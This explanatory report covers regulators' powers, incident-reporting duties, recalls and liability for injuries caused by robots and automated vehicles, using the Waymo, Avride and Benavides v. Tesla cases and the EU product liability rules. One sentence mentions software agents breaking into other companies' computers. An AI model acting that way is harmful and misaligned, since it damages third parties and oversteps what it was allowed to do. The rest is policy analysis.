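A company can take any of these steps with its own robots, except suspending a permit. The authorities that can order them differ by country and type of robot.

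| Measure | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting use | State permit agencies; NHTSA, for vehicles it has exempted from design standards | National vehicle and product-safety authorities | Transport secretary, for authorised self-driving vehicles; Health and Safety Executive, at work |
| Rolling back a version | Normally only as part of a recall | As a corrective measure | As a corrective measure |
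| Software recall | NHTSA for vehicles, the Consumer Product Safety Commission for consumer products, the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices | National authorities; the European Commission in some vehicle cases | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency for vehicles, product-safety and trading-standards officials for consumer products, the medicines regulator for medical devices |
| Suspending a permit | State agencies, such as California's DMV | The national or local body that issued it | Transport secretary |
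| Withdrawal | The recall authorities and the courts | National authorities | The recall authorities; the transport secretary can also withdraw a vehicle's authorisation |

NHTSA does not approve driving software before companies use it, so it usually acts only after something has gone wrong. It has more control over vehicles that need an exemption, such as some built without a steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency can attach operating terms to an exemption and change them quickly as safety problems arise. The UK transport secretary's powers come from the Automated Vehicles Act, which is not yet fully in force.

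Regulators differ in how quickly they can stop a dangerous factory robot. A British health and safety inspector can serve a prohibition notice that stops the machine immediately. If an American employer refuses to switch one off, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has to ask a federal court for an order.

### Which injuries companies must report

An authority can act only on injuries it hears about. For automated vehicles in the United States, the main reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies when the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before a crash until its end. The company must report within five days of learning that:

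- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed; or
- a vehicle had to be towed away.

Companies report most lesser crashes of automated vehicles monthly. A lawsuit or news story counts as notice of a crash, even if the company has not verified it. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The tow-away rule no longer covers driver-assistance systems, which still need an attentive driver. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised NHTSA for scaling back the requirements.

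From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies under the amended order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. The agency is drafting a rule to add the reporting duties to its permanent regulations.

Other duties depend on where the injury happened or how the law classifies the robot.

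| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace rule | Employer | Work-related death; hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours; 24 hours |
| US medical-device rule | Maker; hospitals have their own duty | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Usually 30 days for the maker, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
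| US consumer-product law | Maker, importer or seller | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU medical-device law | Maker | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public-health threat |
| EU general product safety law | Maker | Deaths and serious harm to health from consumer products | Without undue delay |
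| UK workplace rule (RIDDOR) | Employer or whoever controls the premises | Deaths and listed injuries, including to members of the public taken to hospital | Usually 10 days |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put their name on them, to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They must report within 15 days, or 10 for a death. They also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. This restriction is valuable for robots that receive frequent updates.

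Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but in practice the reporting duty starts with the high-risk rules, on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for products in Section A of Annex I. It will apply to few robots, because Article 73 doesn't directly cover the driverless cars and machinery in Section B. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already deals with injuries. The patrol robot that recognises faces is one of the few robots the duty will cover, and only if its face recognition led to the injury.

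The clearest gap in US reporting rules is for a delivery robot that knocks down a passer-by. The standing order applies only to the companies it names and to vehicles made primarily for public roads, which probably excludes a robot made for pavements. Such a robot is not a medical device, and it is unlikely to count as a consumer product because the operator usually owns it. OSHA's rule covers only workers. The parking attendant in the Arizona lawsuit was at work, so her employer would have had to report the injury if she had been admitted to hospital, but the employer knew nothing about the robot's software. A city permit may require a report where federal law doesn't. The same gap may exist when a humanoid hired for a show hurts a spectator. Britain's workplace rule covers members of the public, but it exempts most accidents caused by vehicles moving on a road.

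Near misses go largely unreported as well. NHTSA's order requires a report only if there is a physical impact, so a driverless car that passes a school bus while a child is crossing doesn't have to be reported if it misses the child. Much of the evidence against Waymo came from the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles.

### Avride's 16 crashes

The robotaxi company Avride has offered public rides in Dallas through Uber since December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and striking objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency cited possible "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

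In August, Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the cars could swerve or merge without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. Avride said the cause was that its software could carry out an inaccurate manoeuvre "with high confidence". NHTSA's opening notice records an operator in the driver's seat in every crash. These operators had the authority and the controls to intervene, but often had too little warning to take over.

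Avride had corrected the problem before the investigation began. It released three updates between January and March, and every car had the last of them by April 27. The updates limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software predicted a conflict. But Avride did not identify the underlying condition as a defect until August 13, after NHTSA had demanded information and the company had reviewed its crashes, near misses and operator takeovers together. Engineers can evidently spend months repairing a fault without anyone in the company treating it as a reportable danger.

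The recall addresses sideways manoeuvres but not the failures to slow for traffic or avoid stationary objects, which NHTSA is also investigating. A further update, which 60% of the fleet had by August 8, warns the operator of a possible collision. Its value depends on how early the warning comes, since operators were already short of time.

According to The Machine Record, Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. The updates could have caused the decline, but so could driving more miles on easier roads. To tell which, the company would need to compare similar roads before and after each update.

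### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for these buses to a software release dated August 20, 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on.

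Waymo's monitoring detected an event on September 22 that the company later recognised as the first known case. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company sent corrected software to the fleet between November 5 and 17. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and knew of no collisions. On December 2, it decided on a recall.

By then the Austin school district had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the software changes were sufficient. The district said violations had continued after the update. NHTSA gave Waymo until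 January 20 to answer questions, including whether the recall went far enough, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

On January 12, 2026, before that deadline, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer about the bus's signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and five others passed the same bus. The November correction may have worked as Waymo described and still not have prevented this incident, because it addressed a different cause of passing school buses.

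On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists six violations in Atlanta as well as the 19 in Austin. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

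*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This claim is consistent with the later incidents if most of them happened between November and March, or if some led to no citation. Either way, the November 2025 correction did not end the problem, which makes Waymo's refusal to pause for a few hours each school day harder to defend.

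### Why a correction is hard to verify

A programmer who changes a hand-written rule can often list the situations in which it applies. Retraining a learned policy changes many parameters at once, and those parameters also affect other behaviour. Seen from outside, Waymo's August release had this kind of side effect. A change to prediction altered what cars did at school buses, although the feature that made them move off predated the release. Engineers who tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate might not have noticed.

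Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the policy unchanged and adding a hand-written limit, as Avride's lane-change restrictions appear to do. Such a limit is easier to test, but it still depends on perception. A rule against passing a school bus with its stop arm out has no effect if the software or a remote worker fails to recognize that the arm is out.

Time without another accident is weak evidence when the accident was rare to begin with. The formula for passing n tests in a row also gives the highest failure rate p that a clean record leaves plausible. A clean run would still happen 5% of the time if

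(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The care robot hit a kneeling person in 400 of 1,000 simulated variations. If the maker retrains it and it hits nobody in 1,000 new variations, that is a great improvement, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A fleet that meets 1,000 kneeling people a day could then have up to three collisions a day.

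Under the rule, corrections of common failures take fewer miles to confirm. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, when its fleet was covering roughly two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Less than two weeks without a citation would show, with 95% confidence, any drop in the rate. Showing a tenfold drop would take about 36 million miles, or 18 weeks. Only weeks when school buses are running count, and citations leave out violations that nobody recorded. For an injury that happens once in 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show any improvement, which would take nearly three years at that pace.

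The software will change within three years, and the earlier miles may no longer count after an update. Simulation can run the rare scene thousands of times in a day, but the resulting bound applies to simulated scenes and may not hold for real ones. The maker also has to keep some test scenes out of retraining. Otherwise the policy may learn to handle the test scenes and little else.

### Conditions for return to service

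Cars returned to service too early can make similar mistakes again, as Waymo's did at motorway roadworks in 2026. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. This time Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed motorway trips on June 25.

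The April restriction ended once Waymo had dealt with the kind of closure that had caused the trouble in Phoenix. The standard it adopted in May was better, and it suggests what a company should have to show after a serious injury:

1. Investigators can reproduce the failure, or the company can describe the conditions in which it occurs and keep the robots out of them.
2. The company has kept the old software and the incident data, so that the correction does not destroy the evidence.
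3. The corrected version passes the original scene and many variations that the developers did not train on. The company states how many trials it ran and compares the resulting upper bound with how often its fleet meets such a scene.
4. The new version does no worse than the old one on a broad set of other tasks, including recordings of ordinary operation.
5. Someone outside the team that made the correction approves the return. After a permit suspension, this is the regulator.
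6. The robots return in stages, and the company has written down in advance what would make it stop them again.

Vehicle makers will soon have to do some of this anyway. In June 2026, countries including the United States, China and Japan voted for a UN regulation on automated driving. The draft on which NHTSA sought comments required monitoring after deployment and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. If an injury contradicts the safety case, the maker should have to revise the case before the vehicles return to service.

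Requiring all six conditions would be excessive for a robot vacuum that bruised someone's ankle, and a long halt might put a small manufacturer out of business. The number of trials and the degree of outside review can depend on how badly the robot could hurt someone. Every maker should keep the old software, since doing so costs very little.

A staged return limits harm better than it detects flaws. In the delivery example, suppose the company sends out 50 of its 1,000 robots for two weeks, and the flaw is still there. Over 14,000 trips, the company should expect 0.2 injuries, compared with four if the whole fleet had returned. But there is about an 82% chance that nobody gets hurt, and the company might then wrongly conclude that it has fixed the flaw. It would learn more from near misses. If the flaw makes a robot pass dangerously close to someone 100 times for every person it injures,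 the 50 robots should produce about 20 near misses, so these should trigger another halt, as injuries do.

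## Compensation: obtaining the evidence and proving the claim

Correcting a fleet does nothing for the person it has already injured, who may have hospital bills and no income. To win compensation in court, an injured person ordinarily has to prove three things:

- Fault or defect: somebody was careless, or the robot was less safe than it should have been.
- Damage: they suffered an injury, with costs that they can show.
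- Causation: the carelessness or the defect led to the injury.

In American and British courts, the claimant must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true. In many courts in continental Europe, the claimant must firmly convince the judge, which is harder.

Damage is usually easy to prove, because medical records and payslips can establish it without any data from the robot. Fault and causation are harder to prove when the robot's decision is unexplained. If a delivery robot reverses into someone and nobody knows why, she can't easily show which of its engineers' choices was careless, or whether a different choice would have kept the robot from reversing.

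How much this matters depends on what counts as a defect. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests that Florida's courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. If a robot knocks over a pedestrian, a jury can apply this test without knowing anything about the robot's software. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Nobody can identify which parameter in a learned policy should have been different, but the alternative can lie outside the policy, such as a weaker motor or a rule against reversing when someone is close behind.

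Many claims fail on cost before anyone reaches the question of proof. A claim is worth bringing only if

p × D > E

where p is the chance of winning, D is the compensation and E is the cost of the case that the claimant can't recover. With an even chance of winning $60,000, it makes no sense to pay experts $100,000 to decode a recorder and re-run a policy. Lawsuits therefore tend to examine the worst injuries and leave the broken wrists alone.

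### The crash in Key Largo

The best-documented dispute over a machine's crash data involves a car with a human driver. On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

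McGee settled with Angulo and the family. Her sister, Neima Benavides, sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Tesla responded that McGee alone had caused the crash. Tesla (2025) argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

### The file Tesla said it could not find

When a Tesla crashes, its computer saves camera images and other data in a file called a collision snapshot and sends it to the company. The company can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the software detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and this video in May 2023.

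Tesla produced footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records Tesla's explanation that it normally lists each snapshot under the identity number of the car's computer and stores the unpacked files under a trip number. The company said it searched for the listing and the files, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

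In fact, the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre, in a visit that one of the company's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied data from the computer behind the central screen and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, which ran Autopilot. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew the testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

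When the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024, Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot computer to see what it held. Doing so could have destroyed evidence, because a running computer can update itself and overwrite deleted files. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the computer's contents. That October, he opened a forensic copy and within minutes found the data, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

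Tesla then acknowledged that it had the file on its own servers. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. One of its Autopilot engineers testified that someone had probably acted to delete the central copy. That testimony is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that Tesla had the file all along, unless the deletion was incomplete.

In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' requests to rule against Tesla outright or to treat the car's defectiveness as settled. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs already had it, with three months left before trial. But she found that Tesla had been negligent in handling the data and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs from the delay, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

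Another court judged Tesla more severely in a case over the 2021 deaths of Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. In October 2025 the judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over documents, according to the ruling quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla did not produce 123,000 pages until July 2025, more than a year and a half after the later order. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* covers the Garcia case correctly, but its later *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly assigns the finding to Benavides, where Bloom had found no intent.

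### What the recovered data proved

The video showed the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

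The distances do not fully support either side. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the vehicle detection came 1.9 seconds before impact. Braking at 0.8 g, the car would have needed about 160 feet to stop, so it could have avoided the SUV only by starting to brake within about a tenth of a second of the detection. But if it had started half a second after the detection, it would have hit the SUV at about 29 mph. The plaintiffs also said that the radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet, which would have left about two seconds to begin an emergency stop.

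None of this explains why the software planned a path through a parked vehicle, but the plaintiffs did not have to explain it. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. A lawyer for someone injured by a robot running a learned policy can likewise challenge people's decisions about where and how the policy would run.

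The Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla, objects that none of the three was customary in 2019 and that Florida law judges a design by what was known at the time. It adds that braking for objects beside the road would produce false alarms, which could cause rear-end collisions. These are serious objections to automatic braking but weaker ones to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which requires a map and a company decision more than a new sensor. A carmaker that sells an unusual capability may also need to provide safeguards that ordinary cars don't have.

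### The verdict and the appeal

Before trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Fortune (2025) quotes her view that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

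| Award | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Sum | $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to court papers reported by Fortune (2025).

Nobody can be sure how much the missing file influenced the jury. Tesla called it an irrelevant sideshow that had prejudiced the trial, and a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect. In a webinar days after the verdict, Koopman put more weight on Tesla's marketing and on the fact that the victims had never agreed to take part, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The victims were bystanders,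 which also mattered legally. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the whole award to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share of the compensation, which would reduce the whole award to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

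Later claimants may not be able to recover data this way. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the file from a car that crashed today. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who spoke alongside Koopman, described how physical evidence is also lost when insurers sell wrecked cars for parts before anyone has examined them. Someone hurt by another person's robot should therefore immediately ask the owner, the maker and the insurers in writing to keep the robot switched off and not to sell it.

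### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU adopted its product liability rules in 1985 and revised them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revision, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A claimant must prove defect, damage and causation but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, among other factors.

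Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately, so the developer of a learned policy can be liable alongside the robot's maker. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help when a recorder stores its data as four-digit codes.

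Article 10 lets the court presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product without a log that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.
- Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

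The court can presume causation on the last of these grounds too. It also presumes causation if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The company can rebut every presumption.

Under these rules, Tesla might have faced more than legal fees over the snapshot. Bloom would not treat the defect as proven without evidence of bad faith and prejudice. The directive presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence and does not mention motive, although a European court might still excuse the failure if the file turned up well before trial. The directive also does not help with data that never existed, because a company can disclose only what it has.

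### A home robot that breaks a visitor's wrist

Suppose a man in Ghent buys a humanoid robot in May 2027 from a Chinese maker, through an importer in Rotterdam. An American company trained the robot's policy. In October, a week after an update, the robot is clearing the table when its arm swings into a guest, Clara, and breaks her wrist.

1. She checks which law applies. The robot went on sale after the cut-off, so the new directive does. If her host had bought it in the summer of 2026, the 1985 rules would normally apply, with no presumptions of this kind.
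2. She chooses whom to sue. The maker, the importer and the company that trained the policy can each be liable for the full amount, and she can pick the importer because it is nearby. The directive does not cover her host, who is liable only under Belgian law.
3. She proves the damage with hospital records and lost wages. She can add psychological harm if a doctor recognises it.
4. She makes the claim plausible with photographs, her host's statement and the date of the update. The court then orders disclosure of the recorder data, both versions of the software and reports of similar incidents.
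5. She tries to establish the defect. An arm that hits a seated guest looks like an obvious malfunction, but the maker may reply that nothing malfunctioned, since every part and every line of code worked as designed. A court that accepts this can still presume a defect because of complexity. The preamble gives, as an example of excessive difficulty, having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Clara has to show only that a defect is likely, perhaps with a replay in which the older version keeps the arm clear of her.
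6. She links the defect to the wrist. A blow is what one would expect from an arm that fails to avoid people, so the court presumes causation.

The maker can then use the recording to show that Clara grabbed the arm, which could reduce or eliminate her compensation. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what was knowable, not on what this company knew, so a maker that never tried its robot with seated guests would struggle to use it. The maker cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, as companies usually can, because it still controlled the updates.

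If Clara's host had contributed to her injury, for instance by ignoring a warning light, the maker would still owe her full compensation and could try to recover part of it from him. This differs greatly from Florida. A European court that found the Model S defective would make Tesla liable for all of the victims' compensation and leave it to pursue McGee for his share, but would probably award no punitive damages.

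Clara normally has three years to sue from when she knew of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She still has to find a lawyer, and disclosure begins only when she brings a claim. For a simple fracture, the presumptions may help most in getting an insurer to settle.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that someone had broken a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

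The proposal would have mattered most for claims against people who use robots. Suppose Clara's accident happened in a care home that had not cleaned the robot's sensors for months. The product rules do not cover the home's negligence. She can easily prove that the home missed the cleaning, but she also has to prove that this made the arm swing. The presumption would have spared her the second proof.

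On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that everyone holds the maker of an exploding phone charger liable, and wanted a law that would also cover AI during development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which do not yet apply, and accused the other side of demanding ever more regulation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had similarly said at a summit in Dublin that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

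Under the AI Act, a company can be fined and required to report an accident, but an injured person cannot claim money, so the Act cannot replace liability rules. Kokalari's argument better supports waiting, since no court has yet applied the new product rules. Van Sparrentak's comparison also fits robots less well than other AI, because from December 9 a robot that breaks someone's wrist falls under the same law as the charger. Some of the pressure for new rules comes from recent incidents in which software agents broke into other companies' computers, and the product rules mostly don't cover that kind of loss. For robots, the main gap is negligence by operators. Injuries during a developer's test runs may be another, because it is debatable whether the developer has put the robot into service yet.

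### Inferring fault from the accident

In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) argues that courts need no new liability regime. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident. The rule usually applies only if such accidents seldom happen without carelessness and the defendant, not the victim, controlled whatever caused the accident. Casey argues that nobody has to find the faulty line of code, because a robot's detailed logs record how it behaved and a court can judge that behaviour.

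His main example is the case of Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist in San Francisco. In December 2017, a Cruise car travelling at 12 mph began to change lanes, then moved back and hit Nilsson, who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed him for overtaking unsafely. He sued, accusing the car itself of negligent driving. General Motors settled in 2018, so no court ruled on that claim.

The inference of negligence is weaker when careful companies often have the same accident. Suppose one home robot model in ten has carelessly tested software and hits 20 seated guests per million hours, while each of the other nine hits one. If all ten are used equally, the careless model causes 20 of every 29 such accidents, or 69%, so negligence is more likely than not. If the careful models each hit three guests, the share drops to 43% and the claim fails. Learned policies can fail in surprising ways even after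 thorough testing, so the accident alone may not prove negligence.

Two Florida decisions in 2026 show that whether a claimant can rely on a presumption or inference to help prove a claim depends on the setting. In August, an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that had exploded and preserved the state's presumption that a product was defective, according to Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*. In November, another panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger, because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer negligence unless the motorcyclist disproved it, as Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports.

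### Paying first and arguing later

Other systems compensate the victim without requiring an explanation of the machine's behaviour. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving vehicle's insurer to compensate people the vehicle injures while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the accident but not that it was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer would not pay for an expensive re-simulation over one injured wrist either, but it might for 50 similar claims, and it is far better placed than any victim to notice the pattern. The rule applies only to road vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, so it would not help Clara.

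A no-fault fund goes further and compensates people without a lawsuit. New Zealand's accident scheme pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings after almost any accident, and in return people give up most rights to sue for compensation. Ohio's workers' compensation is a narrower example. These funds pay reliably, but their staff need to know only that an accident caused the injury, which is one reason Ohio's records contain so little about the robots.

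A fund can also weaken the incentive to build safer robots. Suppose 100,000 home robots cause $10 million of injuries a year, and the fund charges every maker $100 per robot. One maker sold 20,000 of the robots, which cause $6 million of the injuries, but it pays only $2 million. If the fund charged each maker for its own record, that maker would owe $300 per robot and its competitors $50. Charging by record works badly for small makers, because a company with 500 robots may have no injuries one year and two the next by chance.

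Under strict liability for operators, whoever runs the machine pays for the harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong. Germany already treats the keepers of motor vehicles this way. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a similar rule for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance, but the Commission did not propose one. The rule suits a robotaxi company, which chooses the streets, the staffing and often the software. It is a much worse fit for an 80-year-old with a care robot, who controls almost nothing about its behaviour and would need insurance to pay a large claim.

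| Route | Does it pay the victim? | Does it reveal the cause? | Does it encourage safer design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring fault | Only after a lawsuit or settlement | Partly, if the company defends itself with its data | Yes, where claims are large enough to bring |
| EU product liability | After a claim, with help on proof | Often to the claimant, seldom to the public | Yes, because the maker pays |
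| Insurer pays first | Quickly, for covered vehicles | Only if the insurer pursues the maker | Through premiums and recovery from makers |
| No-fault fund | Quickly, usually at fixed rates | Rarely | Only if charges follow each maker's record |
| Strict operator liability | Without proof of fault or defect | Only if the operator pursues the maker | Directly for how people use robots, indirectly for design |

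Compensating victims before determining fault serves them best, particularly when an injury is moderate and no lawyer would take the case. It also makes it easiest to leave the cause unexamined, so a fund or insurer should have to give the robot's data to a safety investigator before closing a serious claim. Victims' compensation still has to be backed by product liability, because otherwise the company that can change the design may never have to pay for injuries caused by leaving it unchanged.

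### Redress other than money

The families in the Benavides case turned down a settlement their lawyer called "a fortune" so that a jury could hear the facts (Tollefson, 2025, *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case*). Angulo and Neima Benavides said that Tesla's offer was confidential and that they wanted the public to know how the company had treated them. Afterwards, Benavides said she was relieved that the world knew, but that it changed nothing for the family.

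Few victims can afford that choice, and most cases end without a public finding. In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The family of the girl kicked at the museum in Xiangyang also settled, after complaining that nobody had given them the robot's logs.

A company could give an injured person a written account without waiting for a lawsuit. The account should say what the robot sensed and did, what the company knows and does not know about the reason, whether the same thing has happened to anyone else, and what has changed in the other robots. It should come with the underlying recording so that someone else can check it. Companies will worry that a candid account will be treated as a confession. The law can reduce that fear, as in England, where an apology does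 not by itself count as an admission of negligence. But the law should not bar the facts in the account from being used in court, because victims would then have to give up evidence for their claim to get an explanation.

Injured people may also want a say in the remedy. The parking attendant in Arizona might care less about the sum than about whether the robots on her campus still reverse without checking behind them. She could have the right to propose a change and receive a reasoned answer before the company or the regulator closes the case, and a settlement could commit the company to making that change. She should not write the software herself, since a change that satisfies her could endanger someone else. The amount paid can reasonably stay private, but courts should refuse to enforce a term that stops her from telling investigators or other victims what the robot did, because it protects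 only the company.
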